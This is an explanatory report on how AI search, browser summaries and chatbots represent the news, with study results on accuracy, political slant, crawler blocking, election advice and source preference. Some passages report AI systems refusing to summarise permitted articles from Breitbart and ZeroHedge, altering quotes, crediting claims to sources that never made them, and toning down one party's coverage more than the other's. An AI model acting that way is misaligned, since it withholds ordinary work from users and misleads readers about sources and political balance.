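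This comparison can't establish the researchers' suggestion that the answers are more assertive than their sources warrant, because it compares answers with search to answers without search, not to the cited pages. A model that has just found the answer on a web page has good reason to write "perhaps" less often than one that relies on its training. AI Overviews also come from a different model, Gemini, which may have a terser style. Length also affects the comparison, because GPT's average answer grew from 87 words to 140 when it searched, so it still contained about two hedging words. The average AI Overview had 83 words and contained less than one.

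Slightly better evidence comes from comparing pages cited in the same answer. Pages with many words that express certainty, or many words like "because" and "therefore", had higher coverage than the others. A page that states its claims firmly may be easier to summarise than one full of qualifications. The most direct evidence comes from summaries of single news articles, because researchers can compare the wording of each summary with the original.

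### When a browser summarises the news

Several web browsers can now summarise whatever page the user has open. This involves no search and only one source, so any change comes from how the product reads the page and writes the summary. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested the built-in summary functions of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet on the same 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets, five each from the left, the center and the right. The three browsers produced 41,331 summaries in February and March 2026.

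They then had GPT-5.5 check every sentence against the original article. The article supported 82.8% of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. The share of supported sentences was 88% for Edge, 83% for Comet and 77% for Chrome. None of the browsers was noticeably more accurate for outlets on one side of politics than on the other.

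The researchers also checked 880 sentences from 90 summaries by hand and found problems in 163. Many were harmless, such as the 19 sentences in which the browser added correct background that was not in the article. The most common problem was wrong attribution, which affected 51 sentences and often happened when the summary merged two people's statements into one. Only nine sentences, or about 1%, contained a claim with no basis in the article, but each was in a different summary, so one in ten summaries had an invented claim.

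GPT-5.2 rated the political slant and emotional tone of the articles and their summaries. The browsers reduced slant much more often than they added it, but most summaries of slanted articles kept the slant. On average, 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning articles received a more neutral summary, while about 95% of neutral articles received a neutral one. The browsers toned down the anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it and added anger when summarizing only 2% of the others.

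The changes in fear were less one-sided. The browsers' summaries reduced fear for 21% of the articles that expressed it and added it for 12% of those that didn't. The researchers read 70 articles that expressed no fear but had fearful summaries in all three browsers. Most often, the summaries had condensed a criticism or a threat and weakened the hedging around it. One MSNBC article spent 20 paragraphs on whether the government would send out promised "DOGE dividend" checks, with detailed arithmetic and quotes from both sides. The summaries opened with a blunt statement that the checks were almost certainly not coming. Because the researchers picked articles whose summaries had become more fearful, these examples show that hedging can disappear in a summary, but not how often it does.

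### Republicans and Democrats

The browsers toned down some political opinions more than others. Their summaries were more neutral than the original for 41% of articles favourable to Republicans, but for only 23% of articles hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were similar, at 35% for favourable articles and 33% for hostile ones.

The browsers also wrote some favourable or hostile summaries of neutral articles, so these percentages don't show how the overall balance changed. The last column of this table takes those summaries into account. It shows the number of texts hostile to Republicans divided by the number favourable to them.

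| | Favourable to Republicans, toned down | Hostile to Republicans, toned down | Hostile texts for each favourable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | | | 5.0 |
| Comet | 31% | 20% | 5.0 |
| Chrome | 40% | 24% | 5.2 |
| Edge | 53% | 24% | 7.2 |

Comet and Chrome did little or no net harm to the balance of Republicans' coverage, but Edge made it considerably more hostile. For Democrats, there were 2.8 hostile articles for each favourable one, compared with between 2.3 and 2.6 hostile summaries for each favourable one, so all three browsers slightly improved the balance of their coverage.

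Xia and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the articles. Praise often consists of positive framing and one-sided quotes, which a summary can easily drop, whereas criticism of a politician tends to be an article's main content. This can't be the whole explanation, since the browsers toned down praise and criticism of Democrats about equally often. The researchers add that hostility to Democrats is often a secondary theme in articles that mainly praise Republicans, so a summary is more likely to omit it. They based both points on reading only 20 articles and their summaries.

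Edge seems to be politically biased. Its summaries were more neutral than the original for 53% of right-leaning articles but 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally. Edge usually introduces its summaries as "clear" and "concise", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of the articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats. The model may have been more likely to treat pro-Republican articles as needing correction.

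The direction also depended on the subject. Summaries tended to shift left on abortion, gender and immigration, and right on guns, religion and the Middle East. An overall average can hide this because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out.

All of these results rely on an AI rater. In a check of 25 articles and their 75 summaries, it agreed with a human annotator on 80% of the texts for ideological slant and 82% for attitudes towards Republicans. The researchers had also wanted to include Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but left them out because the browsers consistently refused to summarise their articles. Comet's refusal messages for Breitbart pages cited the user's or organisation's settings, although the researchers could open the articles themselves. The finding that browsers treat outlets of different leanings about equally well therefore covers only outlets whose articles the browsers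 would summarise.

### A fairer summary or a weaker voice?

Whether it is good to remove slant and anger depends partly on the kind of article. In a news report, loaded words can obscure the facts. Xia and colleagues cite research that found that partisan news increases hostility between parties and that negative news puts many people off politics altogether. Someone who would never read an angry article might read a calm summary of it.

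An opinion column is different because it is published for the author's judgement. Comet wrote that one article argued it was misleading to blame Trump for something. Edge wrote that the same article discussed whether Trump was responsible and argued that a critic had oversimplified the facts. Edge's version isn't false, but it makes a defence of Trump read more like an even-handed discussion. If browsers summarised all columns this way, readers would have trouble finding out what columnists think.

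Anger can also be justified. An article about a wrongful conviction written without anger may lead readers to think that nothing very serious has happened. Journalists use emphasis and tone to show what they consider important, and a reader who gets only the facts loses that information.

Neutral wording can also hide a slanted choice of facts. A partisan author chooses both the facts and the adjectives, so a summary that drops the adjectives but keeps the choice of facts removes a useful sign of bias. Some media researchers have argued for this reason that openly evaluative language makes a journalist's bias more transparent. A browser that summarizes a one-sided article in calm, neutral language may mislead readers more than one that preserves the tone.

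Each of Edge's summaries may be less slanted than the original article, but together they are less favourable to Republicans. A product can therefore be fairer to the reader of one article while being less fair between political sides. Even people who prefer neutral summaries should object if a browser tones down what one party's supporters write more than what the other's do.

A summary can report an author's anger without copying its tone. For example, an AI browser could say in calm language that a columnist is furious about a decision, and explain why. The reader would then know both the facts and the author's view of them. This only works if the summary attributes the view to the right person, which AI products often fail to do.

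### Putting words in the wrong mouth

The largest body of evidence on wrong attribution comes from public broadcasters. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, recruited 22 organisations in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they put 30 news questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then judged 2,709 answers.

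The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common of these, affecting 31% of answers, followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited a source incorrectly or in a way that nobody could check. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini listed the causes "according to CBC News" and gave five links, none of them to CBC. These errors may be partly due to the questions, which each asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. People who don't make such a request may see fewer of these errors.

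Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. During a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, their union's leader said members could not afford "savage pay cuts". Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. The milder wording would have been acceptable as a paraphrase, but in quotation marks it misleads readers about how strongly she spoke.

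Assistants also presented opinions as facts. Copilot took a Czech politician's praise of NATO from an interview and stated it as fact, without mentioning him. Perplexity, by contrast, attributed a claim to a source without evidence. It found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

Such mistakes can damage a publisher that did nothing wrong. In a separate BBC survey, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors.

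Xia and colleagues' browser results are closer to the broadcasters' results than the headline figures suggest, although the paper presents them as better news. The browser study counts sentences, whereas the broadcasters' study counts whole answers. The browser summaries in the hand-checked sample had about ten sentences each, so even a small error rate per sentence affects most summaries. Only 42% of Comet's summaries, 25% of Edge's and 12% of Chrome's were accurate in every sentence, while the broadcasters' journalists found at least a minor problem in 81% of answers. The browser summaries are still likely to be better, because a browser already has the right article open and an assistant has to find it. The journalists may also have been strict, since many of the errors involved their own employers.

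The assistants had improved since an earlier test. In the BBC's own set of answers, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in the new study, and the share with serious confusion between fact and opinion fell from 12% to 3%. This comparison is rough, because the earlier test used paid versions of some assistants and the new one used only free versions.

The models the broadcasters tested are well out of date. The EBU still relied on the 2025 figures when it called for stricter rules on AI news in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's international survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

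## Who is left out because of blocked or paywalled pages?

An AI product cannot summarise an article if it has no access to the text. Many newspapers try to block AI companies from their articles, or let only subscribers read them. Political parties, campaign groups and councils want their material to be widely read, and usually publish everything for free. AI answers could therefore rely more on what politicians and officials write about themselves, and less on the journalists who check it.

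### How a publisher blocks a crawler

A publisher usually blocks crawlers with robots.txt, a text file at the site's main address that lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should stay out of. The file is only a request, so a crawler that ignores it still gets the pages. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism note in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) that robots.txt is a widely accepted standard but has no legal force. Publishers who want more certainty can set their servers to refuse any crawler they recognise.

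AI companies collect pages both for training and for search, and a newspaper can block the crawlers for one without blocking those for the other. If it blocks only the training crawlers, later models will learn less from its articles, but an AI search product can still find and cite them. If it blocks only the search crawlers, the product cannot retrieve today's articles, but the model may still have learned from older ones. Neither block affects models already trained on its articles.

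How much choice publishers had in 2025 depended on the company. They could control whether they appeared in ChatGPT's search by allowing or blocking OpenAI's crawler, OAI-SearchBot. Google had created Google-Extended to let publishers keep their articles from Gemini while staying in Google Search. Microsoft's Copilot used the same crawler as Bing, so a newspaper could block it only by leaving Bing. The crawlers behind Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek were not publicly known, so publishers could not block them by name. Google's AI Overviews were especially hard to refuse. Jaźwińska reported in a later Columbia Journalism Review article that, according to testimony in the antitrust case against Google, the company could use articles in AI Overviews even if the publisher had opted out of AI training.

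A paywall shows a crawler without a subscription only what other non-subscribers see, often the headline and first few lines. A licensing deal can remove both blocks and paywalls, because the publisher typically gives the AI company direct access to its articles. OpenAI had signed 17 such deals by February 2025. According to the American think tank Brookings, the most visible part of this market consists of confidential agreements with the major AI companies. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether a deal also covers how prominently the product displays the articles.

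### Blocks that leaked and deals that didn't help

Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar tested in February 2025 whether blocks and deals had the intended effect. They took an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked eight AI search tools to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts whose original article appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 excerpts and never declined to answer.

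The blocks did not reliably keep articles out. Perplexity Pro, the paid version, correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles it should not have had access to. The free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled *National Geographic* articles, although the magazine blocked Perplexity's crawlers and had no deal with the company. These results don't prove that Perplexity ignored robots.txt, because a product can also find an article's text on other websites that quote or republish it. For example, *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT used a copy of one of its articles on Yahoo News and linked to Yahoo instead of the newspaper. Yahoo was Claude's most-cited news outlet in the study of the 2026 Senate races, so other publishers' work may be reaching voters under Yahoo's name.

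Allowing crawlers or signing licensing deals did not guarantee correct citations either. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot, yet it declined more questions than it answered. Ten publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. Among the publishers with licensing deals, *Time* did comparatively well, but ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner had a partnership with OpenAI. Perplexity Pro cited republished copies for three of ten articles from its partner, the *Texas Tribune*.

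The researchers ran each query only once, on models that are now several generations old, so the error rates are a poor guide to today's products. The task was also unusual, since few people ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt. Articles probably still appear on more than one website, and a block on one site probably still doesn't cover the copies on others. Later evidence also suggests that a deal with an AI company can make a publisher more visible without making the citations more accurate. A few months after the Tow Center's test, Minici and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini ranked OpenAI's partners higher than other systems did.

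### Reliable sites block more often

Reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, so blocking may leave AI products with worse sources as well as fewer. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of the reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Across six snapshots from September 2023 to May 2025, reputable sites added more and more crawlers to their files, while the share of misinformation sites that blocked any stayed below 10%.

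The likely reason is money. A newspaper that pays reporters loses income if people read its work elsewhere, but someone who publishes false stories to influence opinion benefits when others copy them.

Blocking could raise the share of misinformation among the pages a crawler collects. Suppose, as an invented example, that the web has 1,000 reputable pages and 100 misinformation pages on a subject, so misinformation makes up 9% of the total. If 60% of the reputable pages and 9% of the misinformation pages block a crawler that obeys robots.txt, it can collect 400 reputable pages and 91 misinformation pages. The share of misinformation roughly doubles, to 19%.

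This is close to a worst case, because a site that blocks one AI crawler may admit others. The share of misinformation in the answers also need not match the share among the pages a crawler can collect, because pages are ranked and selected before they are used. In Yang's data, about 90% or more of the news citations went to high-quality outlets, even though many such outlets were already blocking crawlers. Blocking is more likely to do harm on subjects that only a few reliable outlets cover, where two or three blocks can remove all of them.

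### Why chatbots recommended Japan's Communist Party

The most detailed study of how blocking might affect political answers is Miyazaki and Hall's *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (2026), which covers Japan's snap election of 8 February 2026. The campaign lasted only 13 days, and voters had eleven parties to choose from on the party-list ballot. During the last week, Miyazaki and Hall asked AI models in Japanese which of these parties an invented voter should support.

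The researchers used GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one that searched the web and one that also searched the social network X. Each prompt described a voter by gender, region and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. Most prompts also named the issue that mattered most to the voter and gave a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on it. The 12 issues, from the constitution to married couples' surnames, made 24 opinions, plus a version with no opinion. Combining all of these details made 1,100 voters. They ran these voters through the models on up to seven days, for 36,300 profiles in total.

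When the voter expressed no opinion, the models did not lean left. GPT-4o Mini and the two Grok versions recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party in 41% to 50% of cases, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini refused to choose in more than half of cases. The Communist Party's share was below 2% for four models and 7% for GPT-5 Mini.

*AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (Hall, 2026) reports that voters' opinions changed which party AI models recommended far more than anything else about the voters. Support for amending the constitution made the models 50 to 68 percentage points more likely to recommend the Liberal Democrats, while the voter's gender made a difference of at most 7 points. On average, a left-leaning opinion made a recommendation of the Communist Party between 29 points (GPT-4o Mini) and 60 points (Grok with web search) more likely. The party holds roughly 0.9% of the seats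 in the lower house.

Results for individual issues varied widely around the average. This table shows how many percentage points each left-leaning opinion added to the Communist Party's share of recommendations.

| The voter's opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini | Grok without X search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations to politics | +34 | +85 | +88 | +98 |
| Keep the pacifist constitution | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 |
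| Be cautious about an espionage law | +57 | +67 | +85 | +91 |
| Cooperate more with China | about 0 | +60 | +42 | about 0 |
| Abolish the sales tax on food | +5 | −7 | +6 | −2 |
| Accept more foreign workers | +1 | −7 | +6 | −1 |

The models hardly ever recommended the Communists to a voter who wanted lower taxes on food, even though the party wants to reduce the tax permanently or abolish it, as do several others. For a voter who wanted more foreign workers, GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the Liberal Democrats. The models therefore treated left-leaning opinions as a reason to vote Communist mainly on issues such as defence, the constitution and political money.

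On those issues, too, the Communist Party was not the only match. Miyazaki and Hall compared the parties' positions, mostly using a questionnaire by the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun*. Wherever the Communists took a left-leaning position, at least one other party shared it, usually the Social Democrats and often the left-wing party Reiwa.

Part of the effect may come from the prompt, which required a single party. If three parties fit a voter equally well, a slight bias toward the Communists could be enough for a model to recommend them 98% of the time. But this can't explain why GPT-5 Mini and Gemini often recommended the Communists to voters who wanted cooperation with China. When the newspaper asked whether Japan should strengthen relations with China, the Communist Party answered "neither", while the Social Democrats agreed.

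### Did the newspapers' absence cause it?

Miyazaki and Hall point to the sources the models could read. The Communist Party publishes a daily newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata* (Red Flag), on a completely open website. Major Japanese newspapers have used robots.txt to keep AI crawlers out, and in 2025 their trade association called on AI companies to respect these files. A model searching for news about an issue might therefore find the party's account and little else.

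GPT-5 Mini's citations fit this explanation. Party websites, mainly the Communists', were its most frequent type of source in 42% of answers, while national newspapers were in only 13%. Grok's citations don't fit, because the two Grok versions cited national newspapers more than any other type of source, and the business newspaper *Nikkei* was among their most-cited websites, yet they had the strongest average tendency to recommend the Communists. Grok may have had access to newspapers partly because publishers had trouble blocking a crawler whose name they didn't know. Gemini almost never displayed its links, so its citations aren't evidence for or against the explanation.

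The researchers also tested whether models could tell journalism from party publicity. They gave four models a list of 30 web addresses 100 times, with search on and off, and asked which were news media and which were public relations. The models classified newspapers and television networks correctly nearly every time, but often labelled *Akahata* as news media. Miyazaki and Hall concede that this is not simply a mistake, since *Akahata* has a masthead, signed editorials and articles that look like any other newspaper's. Classifying addresses also cannot show whether the models would tell voters that a party owns the paper, which would be a better test of the danger.

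In the strongest test, run after the election, the researchers repeated the experiment with web search switched off, so the models could not retrieve *Akahata* and newspapers' blocks on search crawlers made no difference. If the open website were the main cause of the preference for the Communists, that preference should have mostly disappeared. It became much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed the same or grew slightly in GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast.

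Four newer models, tested on 17 March 2026, also kept recommending the Communists. The figures are the average number of percentage points that left-leaning opinions added.

| Model | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +56 | +60 |
| Grok 4.20 | +46 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +43 | +42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Between +39 and +60 | Refused 96 of 100 times |

Each of these models answered only 100 prompts per condition, four of them without an opinion, so small differences in the table are not meaningful. With search on, the models could also find the election results, which were five weeks old by then. Even so, the preference in GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6 clearly did not depend on live search.

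Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) states that the study's results "are driven by which sources models can access". The runs without search don't support this for most of the models. In the study's appendix, Miyazaki and Hall write that the pattern seems to reflect a structural feature of the models, although they attribute it to the information environment in the abstract.

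Crawler blocks could still have contributed through training. If newspapers also kept their articles out of the training data while the Communist Party's stayed in, a model could have learned to associate certain opinions with the party before it searched for anything. Another possible cause is the party's long history. It has existed for over a century and has opposed changes to the constitution for decades, so it probably appears more often in discussions of the subject than Reiwa, which was founded in 2019. That could be true even if the party's website were closed to crawlers. Researchers could test the two explanations by training otherwise identical models with and without the newspapers' articles, but that would be very expensive.

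The distinction matters less to a voter than to a newspaper deciding whether to unblock a crawler. If the preference is already in the model, opening the archives to search would do little to remove it, at least until developers train on those archives.

### Websites that imitate local newspapers

Unlike the Japanese Communists, who openly own their newspaper, some political groups in the United States run websites that look like independent local newspapers. In an audit that *Politico Magazine* published in September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts asked seven chatbots election questions related to six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

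Novaknown reports that ChatGPT did worst, citing a partisan site in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok did best, at 29.2%. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so these figures represent 17 answers and seven. In 7.7% of all answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%, but the left-leaning networks had also published much more during the period.

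NewsGuard asked about subjects connected to the sites, so these figures don't show the rates an ordinary voter would see. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that displays its ratings of news sites inside ChatGPT and Gemini. That makes an independent test useful, and journalists at the American public broadcaster NPR ran a similar one a month later.

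*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes a network of sites whose owners NPR could not identify. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to a site called the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. Ten Democrats in close House races, including McCann, each had such a site. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those NPR tested, according to *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

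Google's products avoided promoting the fake newspaper sites that ChatGPT cited, so blocking by real newspapers can't fully explain those citations. A search service can recognise a fake newspaper and rank it low even if it can't access the real one. This is harder when nobody else has written about the candidate. Someone who wants to influence AI answers can look for questions with few good sources and publish a page for each.

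One person can use this strategy without a fake newspaper or a large organisation. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses the Ballot Brief, a voter guide that one man built with AI to influence chatbots. In tests by the *Washington Post*, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used established nonprofit guides, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests. Claude evidently had access to the established guides, so they were displaced by a competitor rather than left out because of a block.

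### Local newspapers on local questions

Real local newspapers also seem to be rare in AI answers. Waugh (2026), in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*, reports a British test of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. The test used 30,000 prompts about crime, planning, housing, roads, council decisions and sport in 100 towns and cities. Only one local title, Wales Online, was among the 20 news sources that ChatGPT cited most, and it ranked 18th.

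Searchable, the company that ran the test, sells services that help clients become more visible in AI search, so it benefits if publishers believe that AI products overlook them. Waugh's article reports that ChatGPT cites local newspapers 21.2% of the time and national ones 18.8%, but also that it uses local news for only 0.9% of questions and council or government sources for 81.3%. The first two figures may be shares of news citations and the others shares of questions about councils, but the article does not make this clear, so the ranking of news sources is easier to interpret than the percentages.

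It is plausible that official websites dominate in any case. On questions about crime, police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers. These sites are useful to someone who wants to know how to report a burglary, and a council's own page is the best source for the date of a planning meeting. Official sites are less useful to someone asking whether the police are solving burglaries or why the council approved an unpopular building, because they rarely contain criticism of the people who run them. Local reporters are often the only ones who attend the council's meetings.

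Searchable's results don't establish whether blocks, paywalls or ranking kept the newspapers out. A newspaper can be hard to find even if it doesn't block any crawlers. After the 2025 attack on Heaton Park Synagogue in Manchester, the *Manchester Evening News* had 28 journalists working on the story. Its editor, Sarah Lester, said the coverage appeared on page eight of Google's results (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Manchester Evening News editor says Google AI summaries hurt local journalism*). Lester blames Google's AI summaries and the BBC's expansion into local news for her newspaper's difficulties. A local paper ranked that low has little to gain from unblocking more crawlers unless the search service also ranks it higher.

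### The case for blocking and the cost to readers

Publishers have a strong case for blocking. They pay for the reporting, and a reader who gets the facts from a chatbot has little reason to visit the website, where publishers earn money from advertisements and subscriptions. The News Media Alliance, an American trade association, warned its members in 2024 that without a way to opt out of large-scale scraping, they could not earn money from their content or pay their journalists. A summary that misquotes an article can also damage the newspaper's reputation. Publishers can sue, as *Asahi Shimbun* and *Nikkei* have sued Perplexity, but editing robots.txt is much quicker and cheaper.

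Blocking also gives publishers something to sell, because an AI company that can take articles for free has no reason to pay for a licence. Brookings argues that publishers have more bargaining power than their behaviour usually suggests, because AI products need a constant supply of good new material. That power is greatest when many publishers block at once, which is also when readers of AI answers lose the most. One newspaper's block hardly affects AI companies or readers if ten others report the same news.

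Readers could lose out in the long run if publishers did not block AI products. A product with free access to every local newspaper would give better answers for a while, but if the newspapers then lost their income and closed, it would have no new reporting to summarise. Blocking harms readers sooner, mainly those who rely on a chatbot and do not know which newspapers it could not read. Subscribers can still read the articles directly.

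Hall would prefer that publishers negotiate access, through licences or special feeds, rather than withdraw completely and leave AI systems to rely on material from parties and campaigns. He discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, which develops AI models and would benefit from access to the articles, though his argument doesn't depend on that interest. Negotiated access has so far worked mainly for large publishers. In the later *Columbia Journalism Review* article, Jaźwińska quotes a remark that the people who supply the content are unlikely to be paid because they don't have the email address of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Local newspapers, which are often the only source on their subject, may be too small for an AI company to negotiate with individually.

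Even without a deal with publishers, an AI product could reduce the harm to readers by disclosing what it could not read. For example, an answer about a council decision could include a note that the town's main newspaper blocks the product's crawler, with a link to the newspaper's homepage. Readers would then know that an independent account may exist, and the newspaper might gain visitors.

For elections, Hall also suggests that election commissions or nonpartisan organisations publish the parties' positions in a standard format that AI products can read. Voters already use similar websites, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which had over 21 million users in 2021. With this data, a left-leaning Japanese voter could learn from a model that three parties share their view of the constitution, even if the model could not read any newspaper. Judging whether those parties had kept their promises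 would still require journalists' work.

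## Do agents choose by source instead of merit?

Even when no publisher blocks a page, a model can pass over it because of the site it comes from. Source preference is a model's tendency to pick an item because of its source when the alternatives are equally good. In the brand-name test described earlier, for example, ChatGPT's model put the same product profile in its top three twice as often under one random name as under another. This bias changes what users read in a chatbot's answer, and when an agent shops for them, it can also determine which shop they buy from.

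### The same content under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from six developers. In a typical trial, a model had to pick which of two news stories had higher journalistic standards, when the stories had the same meaning but different outlets' names. Other trials used research papers labelled with different journals or conferences, and product listings labelled with different online shops. The researchers controlled for the order of the items, so each source would have won about half of its comparisons if only the content mattered.

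Many sources won far more or far less than half the time. Larger models had stronger preferences than smaller ones, and preferences among news outlets varied more than those among journals or shops. Models with strong preferences mostly ranked the sources similarly, even when the models came from different companies. Khan and colleagues suggest this is because developers train on much of the same web text. Later training also matters, since two models built on the same version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, had markedly different preferences.

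Some of these preferences make sense. The models chose a paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about health, but 19% when it was about computer vision. They chose the electronics chain Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. Other preferences are harder to defend. Some models favoured news outlets with more social media followers, while others favoured those with fewer. Models also reacted differently to an outlet's age in years than to the year of its founding, although the two contain the same information.

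The form of a source's name can also matter. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when shown the organisation's full name, but in only 53% when shown its handle on the social network X. A model that chooses sources by how their names look might also choose an impostor with a convincing name.

Asking a model which sources it prefers is not a reliable test, because the rankings that models gave Khan and colleagues often differed from the rankings implied by the models' choices.

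### Left-leaning articles or left-leaning outlets?

The news website AllSides publishes three articles about each major event, one each from the left, center and right. Khan and colleagues gave the models the articles on 3,855 events and had them choose one per event. They repeated the test with the outlets' names hidden, then again with the names swapped, so that a right-leaning article might carry the name of a left-leaning newspaper.

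The larger models mostly favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and right-leaning articles did much better under the name of one of these outlets. Earlier research had found that models tend to recommend left-leaning news. The name swaps suggest that much of this tendency is a preference for certain outlets rather than for left-wing opinions. A conservative columnist would have a better chance of reaching a model's users by writing for a centrist newspaper than by toning down the column.

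Users would still see fewer articles from right-leaning outlets, so the models are not politically neutral. Khan and colleagues also describe source preference as adding to a disadvantage for right-leaning stories, so the rest of that disadvantage may come from the articles' content or style.

The researchers then told the models not to favour any news source. This made little difference and sometimes increased the share of left-leaning and centrist articles. One possible reason is that a model already treats those outlets as unbiased, so it follows the instruction by choosing them.

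The researchers also could not explain the preference by how often outlets appear near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News appears there often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appear less often but ranked high. A weakness of this count is that it does not distinguish praise for an outlet's journalistic standards from accusations that it has none.

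### How to measure source preference in a real search

Identical texts under different names are rare outside the laboratory. In a real search, each website has its own items, and the agent may choose one site more often just because its items are better. Song, Park and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Source Preference in the Wild*. They gave 12 agents 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for places to stay and 2,536 for research papers. For each request, the agent wrote a search query, received up to ten results from the live web, and selected every result it considered suitable.

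Song and colleagues split each request into requirements. A request for a weedkiller might require that it is safe for grass, comes as a spray and costs less than $30. Another AI model judged which requirements each result met, without seeing the result's source. The researchers then paired results from different websites that met exactly the same requirements.

The researchers also had to rule out an effect of position. If a list had ten results, the agent saw it ten times, with the results shifted by one place each time, so every result appeared once in every position. The researchers could then compare how the agent treated a Walmart result and the matching eBay result when both were in third place.

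Each comparison has three possible outcomes: the agent selects only the first item, only the second, or both or neither, which counts as a tie. Simply averaging the outcomes for each website would be unfair, because a site might do well only by competing against unpopular ones. The researchers therefore used a Bradley–Terry model, a method that works much like chess ratings and takes the strength of the opponents into account. Each source gets a rating β, with 0 for the average source, and a number ν describes how common ties are. The preference score is

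(e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + νe^(β/2)).

Suppose β is 0.6 and ν is 2. Then e^β is about 1.82 and νe^(β/2) is about 2.70, so the denominator is 1.82 + 1 + 2.70 = 5.52. The agent selects only this source's item in 1.82/5.52 = 33% of comparisons with an average source, and only the other item in 1/5.52 = 18%. The remaining 49% are ties. The score is the difference between 33% and 18%, or about 0.15, so the agent picks this source 15 percentage points more often than an average source.

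All 12 agents preferred some sources and avoided others in all three kinds of search. This table gives the lowest and highest scores among the agents, in percentage points, for some common sources.

| Source | Kind of search | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Products | +11 | +25 |
| Amazon | Products | −6 | +27 |
| Target | Products | 0 | +12 |
| Booking.com | Places to stay | +6 | +21 |
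| Expedia | Places to stay | −21 | −3 |
| Facebook | Places to stay | −52 | −19 |
| ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language technology | Research papers | +16 | +47 |
| Medium, a blogging site | Research papers | −26 | −5 |

The agents largely agreed. Of the 12 sources that Song and colleagues examined most closely, only Amazon and eBay had agents significantly on both sides, and in both cases GPT-5.4 nano was the only agent significantly against. The agents sometimes treated competitors very differently. Ten agents preferred Booking.com, while half of them avoided Expedia.

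These agents used newer models than Khan and colleagues did, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but no version of Claude. Within the Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen family, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones, so there is little reason to expect the bias to disappear as models improve.

### When a worse item wins

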